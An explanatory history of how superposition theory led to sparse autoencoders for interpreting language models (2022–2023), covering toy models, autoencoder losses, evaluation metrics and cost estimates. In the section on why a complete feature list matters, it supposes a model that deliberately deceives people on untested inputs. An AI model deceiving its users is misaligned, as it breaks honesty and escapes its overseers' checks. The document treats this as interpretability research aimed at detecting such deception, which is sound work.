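# From superposition theory to large sparse autoencoders: how an early interpretability idea was scaled up, 2022–2024

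## Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger one to break those numbers into parts that a person can name. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its components and how they interact. In September 2022 it was one of several proposed solutions to a problem that researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, had reproduced in tiny networks. Within two years, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were training sparse autoencoders with millions of units on production-scale language models.

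### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer in turn reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, its value after any layer is the initial vector plus all the changes made so far. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) used this fact in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* when they treated all the layers of one model together.

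A layer consists of attention, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately and is made up of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The vector that a layer produces for one token is called an activation. In the one-layer model that Anthropic analyzed in 2023, the residual stream has 128 numbers per token and the MLP layer has 512 neurons. Anyone with access to the model can read all of these values exactly, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

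Some neurons in a language model have a clear meaning, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responded only to Korean text would be monosemantic. Seeing the polysemantic neuron activate is not enough to tell which of the four kinds of text the model is processing, and switching it off disturbs the model's handling of all four. The individual entries of the residual stream are even less promising as units to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) notes that there is little reason to expect them to line up with anything meaningful.

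### Features and superposition

A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents. The working hypothesis is that the model represents each feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of values across neurons that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. The direction may coincide with a single neuron, but it doesn't have to.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, so any further direction must overlap with some of the others. When one feature is active, the features it overlaps with then appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from almost every token. For example, Korean text and HTTP requests rarely appear together, so their features can share neurons with little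 harm.

A simple example is three features represented by arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active at a time, the direction of the resulting vector identifies it, so two dimensions can store three features. If any number may be active, the vector no longer determines which ones are. The three arrows add up to zero, so raising all three activations by the same amount leaves the vector unchanged, and infinitely many combinations produce the same vector. Choosing the combination with the fewest active features resolves the ambiguity.

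A dictionary is a set of directions, and it is overcomplete when it has more directions than the space has dimensions. Dictionary learning uses only the data vectors to find a dictionary in which each vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few directions. If the superposition hypothesis is right, dictionary learning on a model's activations should recover the model's features.

Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues illustrate another with a simple example. Suppose a model has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common features, never present together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for the first two features, the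 model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so the model predicts better with a polysemantic neuron. This argument, together with experiments on models trained to have sparse activations, persuaded the Anthropic group to stop trying to build models whose neurons each represent a single feature and to decompose already trained models instead.

### The autoencoder and its loss

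An autoencoder is a network trained to output a copy of its own input. The sparse kind has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the input, and a training cost that keeps most of the hidden units at zero. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an activation x with n numbers goes in and the hidden layer computes m numbers:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The output is the reconstruction:

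x̂ = b_d + W_d f(x)

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two bias vectors to make the following loss small, on average over the data:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

Each of the m hidden units is a learned feature. The encoder first centres the input activation by subtracting the vector b_d. For each unit, it then takes the dot product of the centred activation with a row of the encoder matrix W_e, adds the unit's entry in b_e, and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If that entry is negative, small positive dot products also become zero, which lets the autoencoder ignore interference. Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its unit's activation, sums the results and adds b_d back to produce the reconstruction.

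The first term of the loss is squared error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the learned features' activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. The columns of W_d must keep length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns. Cunningham and colleagues use the same weights, transposed, for the encoder and decoder, which halves the memory needed, though they saw some loss of performance on MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues keep the two matrices separate because they found that the encoder templates of similar features tilt away from each other, which helps distinguish the features. They also average the squared error over the entries of the vector but sum the L1 term, so λ values from different papers can't be compared without checking which convention each uses.

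Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful dictionary learning algorithms before choosing a sparse autoencoder. One reason was scale, since they had 8 billion activation vectors to train on. They also worried that a strong enough algorithm might extract features that the model has no means of using. Finding the sparsest combination of features exactly is NP-hard, so the model itself can't be doing it. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as one at reading features out of superposition.

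A researcher can adjust two main settings. One is λ, and raising it makes fewer learned features active on each token but worsens the reconstruction. For a single direction with true strength a, and with the squared error taken as a plain sum, the loss (a − f)² + λf is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero when a is less than λ/2. A higher λ therefore sets weak features to zero and makes the remaining ones too small. With λ at zero, the autoencoder can learn a useless solution. Because MLP activations after a ReLU are never negative, an autoencoder with 512 hidden units could copy the 512 neurons one by one, including the polysemantic ones, and reconstruct them perfectly.

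The second setting is m, the number of learned features. A larger m generally allows a better reconstruction at a given λ and captures rarer properties of the text. In the Anthropic model, new and rarer features kept appearing up to the largest dictionary the group trained. More features also require more memory and computing time, and some end up dead, meaning they no longer activate on any input. In the dictionary of 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 never activated in 100 million examples.

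### What the usual numbers measure

The expansion factor is m divided by n, or the number of learned features relative to the size of the layer. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with expansion factors from 1× (512 learned features) to 256× (131,072). The factor can mislead in comparisons across layers, because 4,096 learned features are 8× for the neurons in their model but would be 32× for its residual stream. Dead features also inflate it, since they count toward m.

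L0 is the average number of learned features active on a token. Training uses the L1 penalty as a proxy for it, because a count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. A low L0 means that each token is described by few features, which makes the description easier for a person to read, but it doesn't show that those features are meaningful. L0 is also of little use without a measure of reconstruction quality, because an autoencoder that outputs only b_d has an L0 of zero.

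Loss recovered measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions. The researcher runs the model three times: intact, with the layer's activations set to zero, and with the autoencoder's output in place of the activations. Suppose the prediction loss is 3.00 intact, 4.00 with zeros and 3.21 with the reconstruction. Zeroing the layer raises the loss by 1.00, and the reconstruction avoids 0.79 of that increase, so loss recovered is 79 percent. These losses are invented, but 79 percent is the real figure for Anthropic's 4,096-feature dictionary, and the largest dictionary reached 94.5 percent. Loss recovered is a better test than squared error because it weights mistakes by how much they affect prediction, but it can overstate the autoencoder's quality. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that a model with its MLP layer zeroed may be an especially bad baseline, and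 they mention informal experiments in which a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP scored similarly high. They also expect a long tail of rare features, so that each further percentage point would take more features than the last. Loss recovered also doesn't measure whether the features are meaningful, since an autoencoder that merely copied the neurons would score 100 percent.

The automated interpretability score, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for neurons, measures how well a unit's meaning can be put into words. One language model reads samples of text on which the unit activates and writes a short explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to predict how strongly the unit will activate on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with the first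 five learned features of one dictionary. Among them, "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, an explanation about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means the last explanation was no help in predicting the feature's activations.

The score lets researchers compare thousands of units without thousands of hours of human reading, but it has known weaknesses. The explaining model sometimes misses patterns that depend on the previous or next token, and the protocol of Cunningham and colleagues does not measure how a unit affects the model's output. If half the test samples are the unit's strongest activations and the rest are random text, a vague explanation can also score well, because it only has to distinguish strong activation from none. Bricken and colleagues therefore drew samples from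 the whole range of activation strengths.

Their most awkward result came from a control in which they shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their model, destroying whatever it had learned, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. Its features got a higher median score than those from the real model. Many of them fired on only one particular token, which made them very easy to explain and predict. A high score therefore shows that a unit has a simple description, but not that it corresponds to anything the model learned. A second test did distinguish the real model from the shuffled one. The language model judged whether the tokens that a unit makes more likely fit the unit's explanation, and its median accuracy was 74 percent for the real model and 50 percent, or chance, for the shuffled one. Even so, the group wrote that it had no metric it trusted more than human judgment.

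### Sparse coding before 2022

None of the mathematics behind sparse autoencoders was new. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained 192 image components on 16-by-16-pixel patches of nature photographs. Their loss was squared error plus λ times a sparseness cost, and one of the costs they tried was the absolute value, which is the L1 penalty. The components became small oriented edges, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they examined the case of more components than input dimensions. The idea reached language through word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older systems assigned to words. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues argued that the vector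 for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had (the garment, the drawn match, the physical act). They recovered such senses by sparse coding with about 2,000 shared directions. Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, then learned one dictionary for all twelve layers of BERT, a transformer from 2018. Training took roughly two days on a single graphics card. One of the dictionary's directions tracked "left" as a verb, and by the fourth layer its activation alone distinguished the verb from other uses of the word about as well as a copy of BERT fine-tuned on labelled parts of speech.

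As a next step, Bricken and colleagues in 2023 sketched an autoencoder with an expansion factor of 100 on a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons. It would have a million learned features and about 20 billion parameters, and because many features are rare, it might need a large part of the language model's own training text. They thought it plausible that the autoencoder would cost more to train than the model had. Much of the field's agenda, they wrote, now depended on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem". It is hard to judge when a promising idea of this kind is ready for heavy engineering. A laboratory that builds too early may end up with a very large dictionary of artefacts, evaluated by metrics on which a shuffled network can do better. But small experiments may never settle the matter if the features worth finding are rare and appear only in large dictionaries.

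## September 2022: the toy models and their estimate of the engineering needed

Before 2022, interpretability researchers often attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition, mainly because it seemed more plausible than the alternatives, but they had no clear demonstration of it in a network. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks small enough to inspect completely, on artificial data whose features they had chosen. This let them check directly whether a network stored more features than it had dimensions. They also made a first, discouraging estimate of the work needed to undo superposition in a large language model.

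### The experiment

The input is a vector x of n numbers, each representing one feature. The group built three assumptions about real features into the data: features are sparse, they outnumber the neurons, and some are more useful than others. Each number xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

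h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each of these directions. Training makes the following loss small:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a weight that the researcher sets. Here n is the number of features and m is the number of dimensions in the activation, the reverse of their use in the account of sparse autoencoders. The toy network's shape is also the reverse of a sparse autoencoder's, because it compresses many features into an activation with fewer dimensions.

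As a baseline, the group trained the same network without the ReLU. At every level of sparsity, this linear network gave each of the m most important features its own perpendicular direction and discarded the rest. The network with the ReLU did the same on dense data, but represented extra features as the data became sparser. In a version with 20 features, 5 dimensions and importances of 0.7ⁱ, the extra features first appeared in opposite pairs, where one direction is exactly the negative of the other. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, and at high sparsity all features did. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs when each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, and all five as a pentagon at 90 percent. A larger network with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave essentially the same results.

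### When sharing dimensions pays

In the earlier example, three arrows lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If each has length 1, its dot product is 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the other two, so WᵀW has ones on its diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. With a bias of zero, the input (1, 0, 0) becomes (1, −1/2, −1/2), and the ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. The input (1, 1, 0) becomes (1/2, 1/2, −1), and the output is (1/2, 1/2, 0), with both features at half strength. If all three features equal 1, they cancel and the output is zero.

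The arrangement therefore helps only if features rarely occur together. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1, that all three matter equally, and that each is active independently with probability p. The triangle's expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features a dimension each and always guessing p for the third gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle has the lower error whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.05, its error is about 0.004, compared with 0.048 for dropping a feature.

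Without the ReLU, the triangle has no such advantage. The input (1, 0, 0) comes back as (1, −1/2, −1/2), a squared error of 1/2, whereas dropping one of the three features gives an average error of only 1/3 when a single feature is active. Elhage and colleagues explain the general case by splitting the linear network's loss into two parts. One part, Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)², falls as the network represents more features. The other, the sum of Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² over all pairs of different features, is the interference between them, and in a linear network it always cancels any gain from representing more than m features. A ReLU removes the error from negative interference when only one feature is active, and a slightly negative bias can remove small positive interference as well. As S approaches 1, inputs with no more than one active feature dominate the loss, so these reductions in error eventually outweigh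 the added error when several features are active at once.

The change from one arrangement to another can be abrupt. The group studied this with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The network can ignore the second feature, ignore the first, or store both in opposite directions. With on/off features again, and importances of 1 and I, storing both fails only when both features are active, which gives an expected loss of p²(1 + I). Ignoring the second feature gives an expected loss of Ip(1 − p). The two losses are equal at p = I/(1 + 2I), which is one third for equally important features and about 0.08 when the second is a tenth as important. As p falls below that value, the better of these two solutions jumps from no weight on the second feature to full weight in the opposite direction. The group found such jumps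 in both trained networks and exact formulas for the loss, and called them phase changes.

Outside researchers had already reproduced the main results when the paper appeared, and two of them qualified the finding about transitions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, without biases, and found that some of the transitions are smooth. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, reported that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI replicated several of the experiments "with very little fuss". These replications make a bug or a fluke unlikely, but they don't show whether the results apply to language models.

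In larger toy networks the features formed triangles, tetrahedrons and other regular shapes. The group thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly specific to toy models. The results on correlated features matter more for dictionary learning. When two features tend to occur together, the network places them at right angles if it can. If it has room for only one direction, it can merge features a and b into their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and discard the difference. No later analysis of the activations can then separate a from b.

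A result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long sparse vector from a shorter one, limits how many features can fit. In various settings, recovering a vector of n numbers, at most k of them non-zero, takes m = Ω(k log(n/k)) dimensions, meaning at least some constant times k log(n/k). In the toy data k is roughly (1 − S)n, so this becomes m = Ω(−n(1 − S) log(1 − S)). At a fixed sparsity S, the number of features can therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of dimensions, not exponentially.

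The possible number of features per dimension still rises quickly with sparsity. The constant is unknown, but setting it to one gives about 145 features per dimension when each is active on one input in 1,000, and about 1,090 when each is active on one in 10,000. Only the growth between these figures is meaningful. The proof also assumes that the network rebuilds every input closely, while the toy networks often fail to represent some features at all. The group hoped that the steep rise came from the method of proof.

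### Computing with shared neurons

Storing features in few dimensions would be of limited use to a network if it had to unpack them before computing with them. To test whether a network can compute with features without unpacking them, Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each input feature, with inputs now ranging from −1 to 1. The network has separate input and output weights and a ReLU on its hidden layer, so the hidden layer has real neurons. The exact method uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with 3 features and 6 neurons learned this method.

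The group then gave a network 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to compute absolute values exactly for 20 features. When each feature was active at least 30 percent of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10 percent, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At 0.1 percent, all of them were highly polysemantic, and the network approximated absolute values for more features than it had neurons. Between these extremes, the most important features tended to keep their own neurons while the others shared.

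The network learned a way for two features to share a neuron. The neuron reads feature a with weight 2 and feature b with weight −1/2, and writes to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. When a = 1, the neuron's value is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the output for a but a spurious 4 to the output for b. When b = −1, its value is 1/2, which gives the correct 1 for b and an error of only 1/4 for a. Nearly all the interference is therefore from a to b. A second neuron cancels it by pushing the output for b far down whenever a is active, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

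Many of the shared neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from the main feature, so a researcher who looks only at those would think the neuron monosemantic. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models. The group did not determine how much extra computation superposition allows, because changing the sparsity also changes the task, so the losses can't be compared. It also left open whether absolute value is typical of what networks compute.

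### How far the results apply to language models

The group was confident that superposition occurs in some networks, but wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". It argued for a connection from four observations that the toy models reproduce or explain. Polysemantic neurons exist in many networks, and they often share a layer with neurons that respond to a single feature. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they are more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer. In language models, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic, which would make sense if that layer has to separate rare cases such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Researchers already knew all of this, so the observations fit the theory but did not test its predictions. Bricken and colleagues' four-feature example later showed that polysemantic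 neurons can have a cause other than superposition.

The toy network also assumes that features are directions, because h = Wx adds them up. A harder test of this assumption came later, and Neel Nanda described it in a comment that Elhage and colleagues added to the web version of the paper. Other researchers had trained a transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations with a small nonlinear network but not with a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for directions. Chris Olah, one of the toy-model researchers, argued that the transformer might be using directions for a different set of features. Nanda found that it was, because a linear probe worked when he asked whether a square held the current player's colour or the opponent's, instead of black or white. Changing the activations along the probe's directions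 made the model play moves that were legal on the altered board. Olah's prediction went against the evidence of the time, so its success is stronger evidence than the four observations. But it supports only the idea that features are directions, since the model could represent a board that way without superposition.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real models. They were much less sure about the geometric shapes and how these form during training. They did not know how often real features occur or how much each matters, so they could not say whether superposition would shrink, hold steady or grow in larger models. The question is still partly open. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder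 features, and they use neurons directly to trace how a model computes its output. This doesn't refute superposition, because a sparse description can still use polysemantic neurons, but it weakens the case for assuming that neurons are the wrong units for every purpose.

### Why a complete list of features would matter

The group's practical motive was safety. It wanted to be confident that a model would never, for example, deliberately deceive people. Testing a model on many inputs can't provide that confidence, because the harmful behaviour might appear only on an input that nobody tried. Someone with a complete list of the model's features could make claims about all of them, including those nobody had thought to look for. In a network without superposition, the neurons would be that list. Conversely, given a complete list of feature directions, researchers could, with high probability,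 use compressed sensing to expand the activations into those of a larger network without superposition. The group therefore counted any method of listing all the features as a solution to superposition.

The group wanted to be able to claim that none of a model's features related to deception takes part in certain circuits, meaning the connected parts of the network that carry out particular computations. They were not trying to show that the model has no such features, since a model that represents the world well will probably represent deception, just as it represents other bad behaviour that people write about. Their claim requires a complete list of features. A partial list can show that a feature exists and what it does, but one missing feature is enough to undermine a claim about all of them. Networks also often place features at right angles to each other when they occur together,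 so a researcher might understand them well on a narrow kind of text. The group thought this inadequate for safety, since the claim has to hold on every kind of text, including kinds absent from training.

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to obtain such a list. Researchers could train models without superposition, find an overcomplete set of directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two by training a model with less superposition and then decomposing it.

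### Training models without superposition

In the toy networks, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss. The group expected the increase to be large for a language model. Such models store information about people who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens, and features that rare can share neurons while adding very little to the loss. Giving each feature its own neuron would take a much larger network.

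The argument assumes that models are limited by their number of neurons, but in practice they are limited by the amount of computation. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each token, so it can have many more neurons for the same computation. The group expected such models to have less superposition and thought it still plausible that a competitive model could have none. In follow-up work that Elhage and colleagues include with their paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer found that toy models with enough neurons and a suitable training method could in some cases be made monosemantic with apparently no loss of performance.

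The same team had already tried a change of architecture on real language models. In June 2022 Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the MLP layers with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a vector into positive shares that add up to one, and the largest entries get most of the total. Multiplying each entry by its share lets strong neurons suppress weak ones. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) stays roughly the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The multiplication therefore preserves a feature that uses one neuron but shrinks one spread over many neurons.

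SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. The team then added LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard size, after the activation function. With this change, the models performed like ordinary ones within 5 percent of their size. This held for models from 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters.

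To measure interpretability, members of the team spent one or two minutes on each of 600 neurons without knowing which kind of model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single idea explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 percent to about 60 percent in models of 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 percent in the 64-layer model. The team didn't know why, and took the smaller gain as a reason to test interpretability ideas on large models, since success on small ones may not carry over.

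LayerNorm also appeared to undo part of SoLU's effect. A feature spread over many neurons can come out of SoLU as a small signal and then become large again, because LayerNorm restores a shrunken vector to full size. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, many more of its weak activations had nothing to do with those words. The check was informal, since he knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after, but it is consistent with performance dropping under SoLU alone and recovering when LayerNorm was added. The team called this recovery the first real, if circumstantial, evidence for superposition over other explanations.

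But it was poor evidence that SoLU made models understandable. The team later became pessimistic about its own measure, because a neuron with clean strong activations may still respond weakly to many other things. SoLU may have cleaned up just the activations that evaluators looked at and hidden other features where they didn't look. In 2023 the group gave up on training models without superposition, partly because of the four-feature example.

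A hybrid approach would change the model only enough to reduce superposition, making the remaining decomposition easier. Training should settle on the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss, and a small change near a minimum barely raises the loss. Researchers should therefore be able to remove a little superposition, for instance with a mild L1 penalty, without much harm to performance. The group offered this as a possibility and did not test it on a language model.

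### The cost of finding the directions afterwards

Decomposing a finished model does not affect its performance, but Elhage and colleagues listed four difficulties with it. One is that nobody knows how many directions to look for, whereas in a monosemantic model one could just count the neurons. More basically, the group had no definition of a feature that it fully trusted. Its working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and no one can check that for most candidates.

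The learned directions would also be "virtual neurons" rather than explicit parts of the model, so researchers would still have to work out how the actual weights connect them. Interference pushes a network to keep features apart during training, but the overlaps are fixed once training ends, and decomposing the finished model does nothing to reduce them.

The fourth difficulty was the engineering. Researchers would collect a model's activations into one matrix, with a column for each neuron and a row for each token. They would then look for two matrices whose product approximates it, one holding the dictionary of directions and the other showing which few directions are active on each token. For a large language model, the group wrote, this would be a "massive" sparse coding problem. The matrix would measure roughly millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and the factorization might have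 to be a thousand or more times larger. AI laboratories had built their systems to train one large model across many machines, which is a different problem.

Even at the low end of that description, a million neurons and a billion tokens give 10¹⁵ numbers, or two petabytes at two bytes each. A dictionary a thousand times wider than the layer of neurons would have a billion directions with a million entries each, another 10¹⁵ numbers. A sparse autoencoder with separate encoder and decoder matrices would need twice as many parameters, about 100,000 times the 20 billion in the autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues sketched a year later.

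The two figures differ only because they cover different things. If the million neurons belong to 100 layers of 10,000, decomposing each layer separately cuts the number of parameters by a factor of 100. Reducing the expansion factor from 1,000 to 100 cuts it by another factor of 10, and decomposing one layer instead of all 100 cuts it by a final factor of 100, leaving exactly 20 billion. A laboratory could reach that scale much sooner, but it would get features from only one layer, and the safety argument required features from all of them.

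## December 2022 to September 2023: cheap tests on synthetic data and small models

Elhage and colleagues had described decomposing a trained model as a massive engineering problem, but they had not tested whether a simple method would find the right directions even in an easy case. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran that test at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. They made artificial activations from features they had chosen, trained a sparse autoencoder on those activations, and compared the features it learned with the ones they had chosen. In December 2022 they published the results as an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, so that other groups could start sooner.

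### Synthetic activations with known features

The synthetic data had 512 features, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, according to Robert Huben's *Explaining Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2023), a guide to the experiment. Each data vector was the sum of about five features, each weighted by a strength between 0 and 1. The team made some features more common than others and correlated their probabilities of appearing. The training set had about 15 million of these vectors.

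The autoencoder was the standard kind with an L1 penalty. Its loss does not refer to the true features, so it could have achieved a low loss with a different set of directions. The team thought this plausible beforehand, as did a couple of other researchers working on the problem. A textbook proof showed that minimizing an L1 penalty can recover sparse combinations of features, but it did not establish whether such a simple network would learn to do this through ordinary training.

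To score the result, the team used cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For each true feature fᵢ they took its highest cosine similarity with any learned direction dⱼ, and then averaged over all h true features:

MMCS = (1/h) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

The name is short for mean max cosine similarity. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the autoencoder learns (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The best match for the first feature has a similarity of 0.8 and the best match for the second has a similarity of 1, so the score is their mean, 0.9. The order of the learned directions doesn't affect the score.

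If the autoencoder also learns (1, 0), the score rises to 1, although (0.8, 0.6) still matches neither feature. The score therefore measures whether the dictionary contains every true feature, and extra directions that match none don't lower it. A middling score is also ambiguous, since a single direction halfway between the two features scores 0.71 without isolating either.

The simple method worked on the synthetic data. With 512 learned features, the autoencoder recovered the true directions for penalties from around 0.03 to around 0.3. With smaller penalties, it could still reconstruct the data well, but it used the wrong directions. Recovery was nearly complete for dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of features, and declined only slowly as the dictionaries grew. A researcher who doesn't know the number of features can therefore overestimate it, and the main drawback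 is extra computing time.

The data were easy in some respects. Readers of the Conjecture report objected that two features per dimension was too few to cause the strong interference expected in real networks, and Sharkey agreed. Another reader pointed out that all the features had the same range of strengths, though there is no particular reason to expect this in a language model.

### Choosing the settings without knowing the answer

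Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so a researcher can't use this score to choose the penalty or the dictionary size. The Conjecture team developed three substitutes on the synthetic data, where they could compare each one with the right answer.

The simplest way to estimate the number of features is to look for dead units among the learned features. Almost none appeared when the dictionary was no larger than the true set of features, but they did appear when the dictionary or the sparsity penalty was too large. A researcher could therefore enlarge the dictionary until dead units appear and take that size as the estimate.

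The loss was another clue to good recovery. As the team raised the penalty, the reconstruction error stayed roughly level over a range and then jumped. The L1 term was also level over a similar range, and recovery was good where the two ranges overlapped. Dictionaries that were too small had no such plateau, because any extra sparsity made their reconstruction worse.

The team also compared dictionaries with each other, since any two that have found the true features must agree, while wrong ones will probably be wrong in different ways. They used the same calculation as before, replacing the true features with the smaller dictionary's directions. The team expected agreement to peak when the smaller dictionary had the right size, because one that was too small would learn blends of features that often occur together.

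Huben read their plot differently. Agreement was highest when the dictionary was half the true size, which suggested to him that a small dictionary learns the most common features one by one instead of blending them. If he is right, high agreement is evidence that the learned features are real, but it can occur even when half of the true features are missing. That would be a serious problem for the safety argument of Elhage and colleagues, which needed a complete list of features.

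The team then trained a six-layer language model on Wikipedia text, using 31 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 numbers. They trained autoencoders on its MLP activations, and all three checks gave different results than on synthetic data. In the second layer, which they took as representative, even the largest dictionaries had no dead units. The loss fell sharply at around 1,000 learned features and was fairly level at around 32,000, but it had no clear peak to indicate the right size. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. An Anthropic researcher, whose group was working on the same approach, commented under the report that they too had found clear bends in the loss on synthetic data but none yet on real data.

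Some of the Conjecture team's explanations were problems they could fix, such as dictionaries that were too small or trained too briefly. Others would have been harder to work around. A language model might represent a feature with a spread of nearby directions instead of a single one, or its activations might contain noise that no dictionary can remove. The December experiments could not show which of these explanations were correct.

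### The estimate of 100,000 features

The Conjecture team suggested that a model of width 256 had over 100,000 features in superposition, or about 390 per dimension. They reasoned that a dictionary with more units than the model had features would have dead units. Their largest dictionaries had none, which implied that the model had more features than those dictionaries had units. The team rightly described this evidence as very weak and tentative. In the first layer of the same model, dead units did appear in dictionaries of around 10,000 units, and the team did not know why. They also recognized that noise in the data might be keeping surplus units alive.

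By this estimate, an autoencoder for a single layer would be larger than the entire language model. With 100,000 learned features on vectors of 256 numbers, its encoder and decoder would each have 256 × 100,000 weights, for a total of about 51 million. A larger model would not improve the ratio if the number of features per dimension stayed the same. A standard transformer layer of width n has roughly 12n² parameters, while an autoencoder with r learned features per dimension has about 2rn². With r at 390, the autoencoder is about 65 times the size of the layer, whatever the width.

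The compute required depends on more than an autoencoder's size, because the autoencoder may need far fewer training tokens than the model did. Still, the team warned that the method might take more compute than training the largest models, and that it might never be useful for the most capable ones, especially if researchers wanted to interpret a model repeatedly during its training. They wrote that building models without superposition was starting to look more attractive.

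Sharkey later regretted publishing the number. In a comment on the Conjecture report, he wrote that many people seemed to have read too much into it despite all the qualifications, and that leaving out the figure, or all the language model results, might have prevented this. The broader question of whether the method would scale was still "a major concern" when Anthropic published its one-layer results in 2023, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024).

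### Repairing the result on small models

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge next used a much smaller language model, with a residual stream of 16 numbers and 64 neurons in each MLP layer. They also made the synthetic data harder by raising the number of features per dimension from two to eight. They did most of this work in January and February 2023 and released it in April. The plots for the language model and the synthetic data now looked much more alike, and the team suspected that the December autoencoders had been severely undertrained.

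They estimated, again very tentatively, that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, and thought that about 600 would be easy to label. That is 32 to 64 features per dimension of the residual stream, compared with 390 or more in the December estimate. The two models are too different to compare directly, but the lower figure gave less reason to expect hundreds of features per dimension everywhere.

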